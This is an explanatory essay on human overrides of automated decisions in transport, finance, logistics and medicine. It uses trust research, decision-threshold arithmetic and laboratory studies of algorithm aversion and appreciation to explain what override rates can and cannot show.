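# When staff overrule automated decisions in transport, finance and logistics, and what it says about trust

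## What an override is and how it relates to trust

An override occurs when a person with the authority to do so replaces, blocks or departs from an automated system's decision or recommendation. For example, a loan officer might approve an applicant whom a credit model has scored too low, or a lorry driver might take a different road from the one the routing software chose. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked whether trust governs how people use machines, as it governs how they deal with one another. Staff sometimes override systems because they distrust them, but they also override systems they think well of and follow systems they think poorly of. A count of overrides therefore needs a good deal of interpretation before it can support conclusions about trust or the quality of the system.

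Three recent cases show the range. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out, according to preliminary findings by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In Great Britain, engineers at the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which keeps electricity supply and demand in balance, sometimes pass over the battery with the cheapest offer because using it would raise the total cost of relieving a congested line. NESO's *Skip rates* says the operator counts each such choice as a "skip". At an Amazon warehouse, a manager asked for the immediate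 shutdown of a program that assigns employees to work areas, and a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement, according to internal messages described in newmoney's *Amazon*.

Only the Amazon case is an override in the plainest sense. The Waymo software had sent the remote worker a question and had no settled answer for the worker to overturn. In a skip, the engineer departs from the order of prices, and may or may not also be departing from a computer's recommendation. What counts as an override depends on how an organisation has divided authority between the person and the machine.

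### Four arrangements of authority

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-step scale to describe how people and computers divide work. At the lowest step, the person does everything. Partway up, the computer recommends one option and the person may choose another. Further up, the computer acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and at the highest step it acts alone. Most workplaces where staff can still intervene follow one of four arrangements, two of which come directly from the scale.

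In the most familiar arrangement, the software recommends and a person decides. When Britain's grid operator brought in new control-room software in December 2023, Energy-Storage.news' *UK's National Grid ESO opens new platform* described it as giving engineers pre-selected lists of units to choose from. Because the person has to act either way, departing from the recommendation takes little more effort than following it. An override here may mean that the person thought the software was wrong, or that they had decided before looking at the recommendation.

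When an automated system acts unless someone vetoes its decision, overriding it requires a person to notice the decision, disagree with it and step in before time runs out. A veto therefore probably reflects a firmer objection than rejecting a system's advice does. A low veto rate is poor evidence that staff agree with the system, because the log looks the same whether they approved a decision or were busy with something else.

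Remote assistance for driverless cars works differently, because the software refers cases to a person when they meet its designers' criteria for doubt. How often the person's answer differs from the software's best guess on these cases doesn't show how reliable the software is on the cases it handles alone, which include any errors it makes with high confidence.

Finally, the person may be able to switch the system off, as a driver does by taking the wheel. This overrides every decision the system would have made afterwards, good or bad, but appears in the log as one event. People who accept most of the system's decisions may still switch it off, simply because they have no narrower control.

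How staff express disagreement with software can depend on how much authority the software has, as Amazon's warehouse tools show. At first the tools only gave advice, which managers could ignore without telling anyone. Once Amazon tried enforcing the software's decisions, a manager who disagreed had to ask for the enforcement to stop. Counting only these shutdown requests would date the managers' objections to the start of enforcement, when some of them may have been quietly ignoring the advice for months. Amazon disputes the wider picture of a revolt. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which draws on Business Insider's original reporting, quotes a spokesman as saying that the company was testing the technology at a small number of American sites and that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

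### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research starts from the definitions in Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, in which a person expects an agent, human or mechanical, to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a machine's output or leaving it running. An override is therefore a refusal to rely on the machine, and the person's level of trust is one of several things that may explain it.

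Lee and See connect trust to behaviour with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload or lack of time can keep people from acting on their intentions. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it. An employee who has a low opinion of a scheduling program may still follow it every day because the boss asks about each deviation. Self-confidence also matters, since the choice is between the machine and oneself, and people can think highly of a system but even more highly of their own skill.

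Because the definition refers to the person's own goals, a machine can work exactly as its designers intended and still give someone good reason not to trust it. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust is based on: performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Suppose a haulage firm pays its drivers by the delivery and buys routing software that minimises fuel. A driver could have no complaint about the software's performance or methods and still decline its routes because its purpose differs from the driver's.

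Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also ask whether a person's trust changes appreciably when the machine's capability does (resolution), and whether that trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole (specificity). Specificity matters a great deal for overrides. Suppose a sales forecast is right 95% of the time in ordinary weeks and 50% of the time in weeks with a public holiday. A planner who roughly knows the forecast's average accuracy and occasionally overrides it at random has calibrated trust in a loose sense, but is useless as a check. A planner who accepts the forecast in ordinary weeks and checks it line by line before each holiday may well override more often, and their trust is better placed.

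### Relying too much and relying too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it or relying on it too little. They use "abuse" for cases where designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. They note that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

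False alarms are a common cause of disuse in their account, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, and the alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off in 1 per cent of sound cases. Out of 100,000 cases, the 100 faulty ones set off 99 alarms and the 99,900 sound ones set off 999, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. Staff who dismiss the alarms will be right most of the time, but whether they should dismiss them depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Lecturing staff about trust would not help much, because the problem is the threshold.

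Two further terms describe tendencies in the person. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the phrase, meant using the machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing information. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well. An older pair of experiments suggests that these tendencies depend at least as much on the set-up as on the person.

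*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, compared two studies in which participants judged whether a soldier was hidden in each of about 200 photographs of terrain, shown for three quarters of a second each. In one study, participants saw a program's answer before giving their own, and they knew how accurate the program was (60, 75 or 90 per cent, depending on the group). Their error rate was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so the researchers concluded that people were more prone to misuse than to disuse. In the other study, participants answered first and then saw the program's answer. At the end they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the program's in ten randomly drawn trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had learned that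 the program had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own.

In the first result, the gap between 0.27 and 0.13 shows that the advice had an influence, but does not by itself show that the influence was excessive. Anyone who gives sensible weight to a mostly accurate program will do worse when it errs than when it does not. The 81 per cent is harder to dismiss, though the stakes came to five dollars at most. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, because a verdict that arrives after the person has answered can no longer bias the answer. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in how they arranged authority. Participants in one took advice picture by picture, while those in the other made a single all-or-nothing choice, much closer to an off switch, and this difference may partly explain the reversal.

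The researchers also asked participants in one of the later experiments to justify their choice in writing. Only 23 per cent explained their refusal by saying they trusted the program less than themselves. Reasons people write down afterwards are imperfect evidence of why they acted, but these do not support treating refusal and distrust as the same thing. Some misuse and disuse of automation does not depend on the operator's attitude at all. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists as one cause that operators may not recognise that they have both an automated and a manual option.

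### Right or wrong, accepted or overridden

Any single decision falls into one of four cells, according to whether the machine was right and whether the person let its decision stand.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Sound acceptance | Needless override |
| **Machine wrong** | Missed error | Potentially useful override |

The two bad cells are the needless override, in which the machine's decision would have turned out better than the person's, and the missed error, in which staff let a wrong machine decision stand. Many decisions are matters of degree, such as how much milk a shop should order, and for these the test is whether the machine's quantity or the person's would have given the better result. The bottom right cell is only potentially useful, because a person can replace a wrong decision with one that is just as bad or worse. The Austin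 case doesn't fit the table neatly. The car had rightly stopped and the remote worker's answer set it moving again, which resembles a needless override in its effect, but the software had requested the answer.

These cells describe how decisions turned out, whereas misuse and disuse describe how a person relies on a machine over many decisions. The two don't always match, because a planner with good reasons for rejecting a forecast will sometimes be unlucky, and the override will be needless even though there was no disuse.

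A row with a higher error rate can still contain fewer errors. Suppose the two error rates from the soldier experiment are plain frequencies (a simplification, since Dzindolet and colleagues derived them from signal detection theory) and the program is right nine times in ten. Over 200 photographs, participants would make about 5 errors where the program was wrong and about 23 where it was right. They would be twice as likely to err on a photograph the program had misjudged, yet most of their errors would be rejections of a correct verdict. At work the cells are harder to fill in, because once someone has overridden a decision, nobody sees how it would have turned out. An override rate, the share of a system's decisions that staff override in a given period, also counts needless and useful overrides together.

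Staff may override a system often because it handles some types of case badly. They may have information the system lacks, such as news of a road closure. The system may optimise one thing while the firm pays employees for another. Employees may fear blame for a bad result and choose whichever course is easier to defend. They may distrust the system, with or without good reason. Or the measurement may be faulty. NESO's method for counting skips, for example, assesses each five-minute period separately, so a choice that lowers the cost of the whole day can still be counted as a skip.

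## What an override rate can and cannot show in theory

Suppose two warehouses use the same software, which makes 1,000 decisions a month at each site and gets 100 of them wrong. Staff at each site override 100 decisions, so both sites report an override rate of 10 per cent.

| | Site A | Site B | No overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that staff reverse | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Right decisions that staff reverse | 20 | 90 | 0 |
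| Wrong decisions that staff let stand | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Errors at the end of the month | 40 | 180 | 100 |

The table assumes that overriding a wrong decision always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates an error. On that assumption, Site A's staff remove more than half of the software's errors, while Site B would have had fewer errors if its staff had left the software's decisions alone. One in ten of the software's decisions is wrong, and one in ten of Site B's overrides replaces a wrong decision, so its staff could have done as well by picking 100 decisions at random.

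The override rate is useful if someone has a separate estimate of how often the machine is wrong. If staff had overridden only 20 decisions at a site where 100 were wrong, at least 80 errors would have gone uncorrected, however good their judgement. If they had overridden 300, at least 200 of those overrides would have been needless. But when the override rate and the error rate are about the same, as here, these limits are almost no help. With 100 overrides and 100 wrong decisions, the final number of errors could be anything from 0 to 200.

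### How much doubt justifies an override

Counting errors treats them as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let C be the cost of a needless override and M the cost of a missed error. Let p be the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, given everything the person knows at the time. Someone who overrides pays C if the machine was right, so the expected cost of overriding is (1 − p)C. Someone who lets the decision stand pays M if the machine was wrong, so the expected cost of doing that is pM. Overriding is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

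p > C / (C + M)

If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, people should override only when they think the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is nine times as bad, the threshold drops from a 50 per cent chance that the machine is wrong to a 10 per cent chance.

Suppose software clears lorries to leave a depot. Holding a sound lorry for inspection costs £100, and letting a faulty one go costs £900 on average. A manager notices something slightly odd about 100 cleared lorries and correctly estimates that each has a 15 per cent chance of a fault. She should hold all of them, because inspecting the 85 sound lorries will cost £8,500, while letting the 15 faulty ones go would cost £13,500. This means 85 per cent of her overrides will turn out to be needless, even though her trust in the software is perfectly calibrated.

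At the same costs, Site B's 90 missed errors and 90 needless overrides would come to £90,000, which is what 100 missed errors would have cost if nobody had intervened. Site A's total would be £20,000. If a missed error cost more than nine times as much as a needless override, even Site B's random overrides would save money.

The threshold can also be very high. If stopping a sorting line unnecessarily costs four times as much as sending one parcel to the wrong depot, the threshold is 80 per cent, and a supervisor who is 70 per cent sure that a parcel is misrouted should let it go. An auditor who later found that most of the parcels she had doubted and let through were misrouted might accuse her of automation bias, although she had judged the odds correctly.

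The formula leaves out some things that raise the threshold. A person who overrides a wrong decision may replace it with another wrong one. If the replacement is right only half the time, the benefit of overriding a wrong decision halves, and a threshold of 10 per cent becomes about 18 per cent. Overriding also takes effort, such as filling in a form or ringing a supervisor. If that effort is as great a burden as the harm from a needless override, 10 per cent becomes 20 per cent. A firm that introduces a form may therefore see its override rate fall even though nobody's opinion of the software has changed.

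### When the employee's costs differ from the firm's

The firm bears the £100 or £900 loss, while the depot employee risks her bonus, her standing or some awkward questions. Suppose her boss demands an explanation whenever she delays a sound lorry, but accepts "the system cleared it" when a faulty one breaks down. A needless override might then be four times as bad for her as a missed error. She would overrule the software only when the chance of a fault was above 80 per cent, whereas the firm would want her to do so above 10 per cent. She will let through every lorry between those figures, against the firm's interest, and her low override rate will look like confidence in the software.

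The override rate rises if the boss has the opposite habits. If breakdowns lead to reprimands and nobody checks whether the lorries she held were sound, a needless override has almost no consequences for her, so a 2 per cent suspicion is enough for her to override. Her estimate of p can be the same under both bosses.

Blame also depends on which mistakes come to light. If a loan officer approves an applicant the credit model rejected and the borrower defaults, her name is on the file. If she turns down an applicant the model approved, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. An officer who fears blame therefore has reason to overrule the model's approvals and accept its rejections. The overall override rate combines both kinds of override, so it doesn't show this difference.

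### Broken legs and private information

The usual argument for letting people override at all comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts very reliably whether a certain man will go to the cinema this evening. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because he almost certainly won't go, and broken legs are too rare to have much effect on the statistics behind it. In the terms used above, the broken leg is private information (something relevant that the person knows and the machine doesn't), and it raises p from a few per cent to nearly 100.

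Most of what staff know is weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a certain warning sign accompanies 40 per cent of its wrong decisions and 5 per cent of its right ones. In 1,000 decisions, the sign will appear with 40 wrong ones and 45 right ones. The sign is eight times as common among wrong decisions, but when it appears the machine is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If overriding a right decision is as serious as accepting a wrong one, staff who see the sign should let the decision stand. To match the overrides at Site A, 80 of them on wrong decisions and 20 on right ones, staff would need a sign 36 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. Staff who treat every odd detail as a broken leg will end up much closer to Site B.

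Some information that only staff seem to have is also already used by the system. A driver who leaves the recommended route because she sees brake lights ahead may be reacting to a queue that the routing software has already allowed for, in which case she counts it twice.

Staff can have good private information in practice as well as in theory. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The override rate alone would not have shown that they tended to override the tool in the right cases.

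### When the machine and the person want different things

When the machine and the person have different objectives, it is unclear which of the machine's decisions are wrong. If a shop loses £1 on each unsold loaf and £3 on each missed sale, its best daily bread order leaves a one in four chance of running out. This is the threshold formula with 1/(1 + 3) in place of C/(C + M). Suppose head office complains to the manager about empty shelves but never about waste, so that a missed sale feels to her like a loss of £9. Her best order then leaves a one in ten chance of running out, so she will raise the software's figure every day even though she fully agrees with its demand forecast.

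Her overrides all go in the same direction. Private information would seldom produce that pattern, because news about a particular day should sometimes point to more bread and sometimes to less. But the direction doesn't show who is at fault. Head office may have given the manager a poor incentive, or the £3 in the software may be too low because customers who find the shelf empty stop coming, and the manager is correcting it.

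*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) examines the same problem among doctors. It proposes a framework, based on information and incentives, for comparing people with algorithms, and a way to produce algorithmic decisions that respect the person's own preferences between types of mistake. It then recommends replacing some doctors and keeping the others.

Counting both missed errors and needless overrides makes it easier to separate information from incentives. If two groups have equally good information but disagree about how bad each mistake is, the group that misses fewer errors will make more needless overrides. Site B has more of both mistakes than Site A. If the two sites handle similar work, that kind of disagreement can't explain the difference, and Site B's staff must be worse at telling which decisions are wrong, either because they know less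 or because they pay less attention.

### Why staff may never learn which is better

So far p has been taken as given. In practice, people have to learn how good the machine is from the results they see, and their own decisions determine which results they see. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this problem mathematically, using the example of a doctor deciding on biopsies.

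For each patient, the doctor forms her own judgement, sees the machine's recommendation, and orders a biopsy if the probability of illness reaches a fixed threshold. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, but she starts with some belief about it. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill, and in the model she revises her belief only after cases in which she ordered one. The researchers call this verification bias.

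An example with invented figures shows how it can mislead her. Suppose 5 per cent of patients are ill, and she orders a biopsy whenever the chance of illness is at least 10 per cent. A better machine flags 90 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones, a worse machine flags 60 and 20 per cent, and the doctor on her own would flag 75 and 15 per cent. She has the better machine but doesn't know it. If she follows it for 1,000 patients, she will order 140 biopsies and find 45 people ill and 95 healthy. Each correct flag should raise her odds that she has the better machine by half, because the better machine flags ill patients one and a half times as often as the worse one. Each false alarm should halve those odds, because the better machine raises half as many. The 95 false alarms outweigh the 45 correct flags, so she loses faith in a machine that is more accurate than she is.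 Her mistake is to ignore the patients the machine didn't flag. She overlooks the 95 extra false alarms that the worse machine would have raised.

With these figures, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that she follows the machine as long as she is at least 82 per cent sure that it is the better kind. Below that, she orders a biopsy only when she and the machine agree that one is needed. This screens out most of the false alarms, so 1,000 patients yield about 34 correct flags and only 14 false ones, and her confidence in the machine recovers. Once it passes 82 per cent, she goes back to following every recommendation, the false alarms return, and her confidence falls again. (If it ever dropped below 18 per cent, she would rely on her own judgement alone.) De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends if the machine is better and the illness is rare enough, which here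 means affecting up to about 16 per cent of patients.

The doctor can also make the opposite error. If the illness is common (above about 36 per cent here, with a biopsy threshold to match), she may become certain that the machine is better than she is when it is worse. She sees its correct flags, but the ill patients it fails to flag go home without a biopsy, so she doesn't learn that it missed them.

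The doctor in the model so far has no dislike of machines, but someone with only the log would see her regularly overrule a superior machine and would probably diagnose algorithm aversion. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an announcement from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, stresses this point. The paper also models dislike by having the doctor give the machine's errors too much weight. In the example, if she gives them double weight, so that a false alarm quarters her odds instead of halving them, she eventually goes back to her own judgement for good.

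This explanation depends on the assumption that she learns nothing from unverified cases. De Véricourt and Gurkan also work out what happens when she learns from how often she and the machine agree and disagree among patients who had no biopsy. She then reaches the right answer, even though she never sees how those patients turned out. So unseen outcomes cause the failure only if the person also treats a case with no result as a case with no information. Busy people plausibly do this, but the model assumes it and can't show how common it is.

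The problem should also vary between jobs. A customs officer who opens only the containers she suspects is in much the same position as the doctor. A shop manager can sometimes tell what would have happened if she had followed the software. If it suggested 40 loaves and she ordered 50 and sold 46, she knows that 40 would have run out. But if she ordered 30 and sold them all, she can't tell whether 40 would have sold.

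A machine's reliability may also affect whether people keep the skill to check it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn from an assistant's verdicts only by checking them, and that they check less when the assistant has always been right. An assistant that is never wrong could then teach its users less than one they know makes mistakes, even if a correct explanation followed every verdict. This prediction comes from a simulated model. If it holds at work, a falling override rate could mean that the software has improved, that staff are losing the ability to notice its errors, or both.

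### Overriding to look skilled

A worker who knows that an algorithm is more accurate than he is may still override it to impress his boss. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, using his own information and an algorithm's forecast. The boss sees both forecasts and eventually the outcome. Highly skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and less skilled workers are less accurate. The worker knows which type he is but the boss doesn't, and the worker wants the boss to think he is skilled.

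The firm wants skilled workers to use their own judgement and the others to copy the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement can't last. If only skilled workers ever departed from the algorithm, any departure would prove skill, even one that turned out wrong, so everyone would start departing from it. In the only stable outcome where the boss can still learn something about workers from their forecasts, the less skilled sometimes follow the algorithm and sometimes override it, although they know it is more accurate than they are. Without an algorithm, the boss can judge them only by their accuracy, so workers do best by being honest.

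The damage can be large enough that the algorithm alone would be more accurate. In Weitzner's numerical example, less skilled workers are right 55 per cent of the time, the algorithm 60 per cent and skilled workers 62 per cent. The arrangement the firm wants would give 61 per cent accuracy on average. In equilibrium, less skilled workers defer to the algorithm in only about 1.5 per cent of the cases where they disagree with it, and average accuracy falls to 58.5 per cent, below the algorithm's 60 per cent.

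Weitzner also finds that less skilled workers override an algorithm more often when it is less accurate. This is partly because they lose less by doing so, and partly because skilled workers then disagree with it more often, which makes disagreement look more like a sign of skill. When an algorithm gets worse, overrides may therefore rise by more than its new errors justify.

The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Weitzner cites research on bail decisions in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but concedes that some of them may simply have made mistakes. He also cites a finding that patients think less of doctors who use computerised recommendations. This is more relevant because it suggests that relying on such recommendations can damage a reputation.

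He says the model suits important, fairly infrequent decisions, such as a treasury department's cash-flow forecasts. When someone makes hundreds of small decisions a day, the firm soon learns how good they are, so they gain little from a show of independence. The model also requires a boss who sees an override as a sign of ability. If the boss sees it as disobedience, staff have the opposite incentive, and the less skilled will hide behind the software.

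### What to observe besides the rate

The most useful addition to an override rate is a check on the outcomes of some decisions that staff overrode and some that they let stand. A small sample can be enough: of 20 overrides picked at random, about 16 at Site A would turn out to have reversed a wrong decision, compared with about 2 at Site B. Outcomes are harder to check when an override prevents the machine's decision from being tried. Where the risk allows, the firm may then have to carry out a few of those decisions anyway, or inspect a few of the cases that staff meant to leave alone.

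Recording both the person's own judgement and the machine's recommendation makes it easier to learn which is better. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who acts only on her own judgement, but notes what the machine would have done, eventually finds this out. Until then, if the machine is better, her patients get the worse judgement. In ESMT Berlin's announcement, Gurkan advises learning from the machine's recommendations all the time, not selectively.

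Staff could also write down, before the outcome is known, how likely they think it is that the machine is wrong. If the machine is wrong in 15 per cent of the cases they rated at 15 per cent, their trust is calibrated, but if it is wrong in only 3 per cent of them, they distrust it too much. The lowest probability at which they override is their threshold, which the firm can compare with C/(C + M) calculated from its own costs. A gap between the two suggests that blame, effort or a different objective is influencing when staff override. Staff may adjust their estimates to justify a decision they have already made, so the estimates are more believable when staff give them for every case in a sample, including those they do not override.

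If staff record the fact behind each override, a reviewer can check whether the machine already had that fact among its inputs, and so whether there was a broken leg. Detecting overrides made for reputation takes different evidence, because a worker who overrides to look skilled will have a respectable reason ready. One test is to compare periods when the boss can see the machine's recommendation with periods when she can't. Overrides based on private information should continue in both, while overrides made for show should become rarer when she can't tell that they are overrides.

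## Laboratory experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

In a laboratory, the researcher usually knows the right answer and what the machine recommended, and often knows what the person would have chosen alone. Most of the outcomes that go unseen in a workplace are therefore visible, which makes overrides easier to judge. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, such as whether people have watched the machine make mistakes. However, most participants are students or online workers with a few dollars at stake.

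### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 2,367 people across five studies to forecast real outcomes. Participants then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. In the first study, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as a business school's admissions officer. They used applicants' test scores, work experience and other details to predict each applicant's later percentile rank among classmates, and the model used the same details. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far each had missed, another saw only the model's results, a third group saw both, and a control group went straight to the choice. Everyone then chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten applicants, with a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles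 of the actual rank.

People who had watched the model make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although its forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both the model's results and the human ones saw the model do better in the practice round. These people still chose the model less often than people who knew nothing about its performance, though in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

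Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this result arises because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.63 among participants who had seen both sets of results. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed, at 2.70 and 2.66. Unlike de Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor, the participants who saw both forecasts can't have been misled by unseen outcomes, because they saw every outcome.

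Some of that fall was probably justified. The instructions described a sophisticated model built by "thoughtful analysts", so anyone who expected it to come close to the truth had reason to lose some confidence when it missed by more than 20 percentiles on average. Equal confidence in two forecasters is harder to justify when one has just done better than the other. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human.

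The effect also appeared when the model's advantage was larger. In two online studies, of 410 and 1,036 people, participants estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as they did, but seeing its results still made people less willing to bet on it. In the last study, 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less willing to bet on it. So pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation, although people did bet on the model more readily when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own.

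### A little control over the forecast

The same three researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, published in final form in 2018. In its first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test, knowing that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32 per cent chose the model's. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could replace ten of the 20 outright.

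A third experiment, with 816 online workers, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 per cent chose the model. With a limit of ten, five or two percentiles, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 per cent. People seem to have wanted some say over the result but cared little how much. Those with a limit of ten moved the forecasts by only five on average.

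The type of control people had over the forecasts affected accuracy. In the airline task, with 1,040 participants, 77 per cent of those who could replace ten forecasts outright chose to use the model, against 47 per cent of those who could change nothing. Yet the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. Some people replaced the model's forecasts with much worse ones, and those who declined the model altogether did badly. Limiting the size of each change worked better than limiting the number of changes.

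These results make override logs harder to interpret. Participants who chose the model with a two-percentile limit changed its forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. As no change could exceed two percentiles, they must have altered more than 65 per cent of the forecasts. A firm that counted every change as an override would report an override rate that high for people who had chosen the model and barely departed from it. Those who rejected the model and forecast alone would have no overrides in the log, because they never saw a recommendation to override.

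Being able to make changes may protect a person's opinion of the machine. In a fourth experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, kept more confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to go on using it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists 12 causes of aversion. Lack of understanding and trust is one, and others include a desire for agency, a belief that certain experts have unique skills, and conformity with what colleagues do.

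### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their main measure was weight on advice, which is how far participants move from their first estimate towards the advice they are shown. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, hears "160" and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. In most of the experiments, everyone doing the same task received identical advice, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from one or more people.

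| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, most of whom they reached through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

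Participants varied widely in how far they followed the advice. In the weight-guessing experiment they moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. That is a larger standard deviation than if they had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, so many must have stayed close to their first answer while others adopted the advice almost entirely. Few may have behaved like the average participant.

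### Why the two sets of results differ

The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Their results don't conflict with those of the control groups in *Algorithm Aversion*, who had not seen the model perform either and preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues make the same point, and they blame later writers for turning a finding about the effect of seeing errors into a claim that people generally dislike algorithms.

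The experiments also differed in the alternative they offered to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues tested whether this mattered with 403 people and the airline task from the earlier research. When the alternative was another participant, 88 per cent bet on the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when it was themselves. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm either way, but they had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. This fits Lee and See's point that reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust.

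Even 66 per cent is well above the 47 per cent who accepted a model they couldn't change for the same airline task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants there knew the size of the model's average error, which may have affected them somewhat as seeing its errors would, and their choice covered 20 forecasts instead of one. Either difference could explain the gap, but comparing separate experiments can't show which one does.

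A bet on one forecaster is also a cruder measure than weight on advice, because someone who would move halfway towards the model's forecast has to choose all or nothing. The 81 per cent who preferred their own answers in Dzindolet and colleagues' soldier experiment faced the same kind of choice.

Finally, people can show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and still underuse it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that had used the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 34 per cent against 24. But the most accurate policy is to move about halfway towards a single stranger's estimate and nearly all the way towards an average of 314. By that standard, participants underused the algorithm's advice far more than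 the stranger's.

In the experiments, people were most reluctant to accept a machine's advice when they compared it with their own judgement after seeing it make mistakes. Staff normally face these conditions at work. The first weeks of a new system are closer to the conditions in *Algorithm appreciation*. If the laboratory results carry over, overrides could rise after the first visible errors even though the system's accuracy has not changed.

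### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by changing their headings, heights or speeds, and there are often several safe ways to do it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, studied how controllers respond when a computer's suggestion matches their own way of solving a conflict. In simulations, 16 professional controllers accepted matching suggestions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

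In the same line of research, controllers nevertheless rejected 25 per cent of the matching suggestions. These were their own earlier solutions, which they believed a machine had produced. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) investigated why in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, an experiment with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. In the first week, each controller worked without help on a simulated conflict between two aircraft on crossing tracks. The conflict came up four times, mixed in with other scenarios so that nobody would recognise it. Two weeks later it returned with a suggestion that followed either the controller's own style or a colleague's different but workable one.

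One possible reason is that controllers don't always make the same choice. Seven of the 14 always turned the aircraft they were handling behind the other one, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. Suppose a controller goes behind three times in four and accepts a suggestion only if it matches what she would do at that moment. If the computer always suggests going behind, she will reject her own usual solution a quarter of the time without distrusting the computer. By the same rule, the three who split evenly would reject either suggestion half the time.

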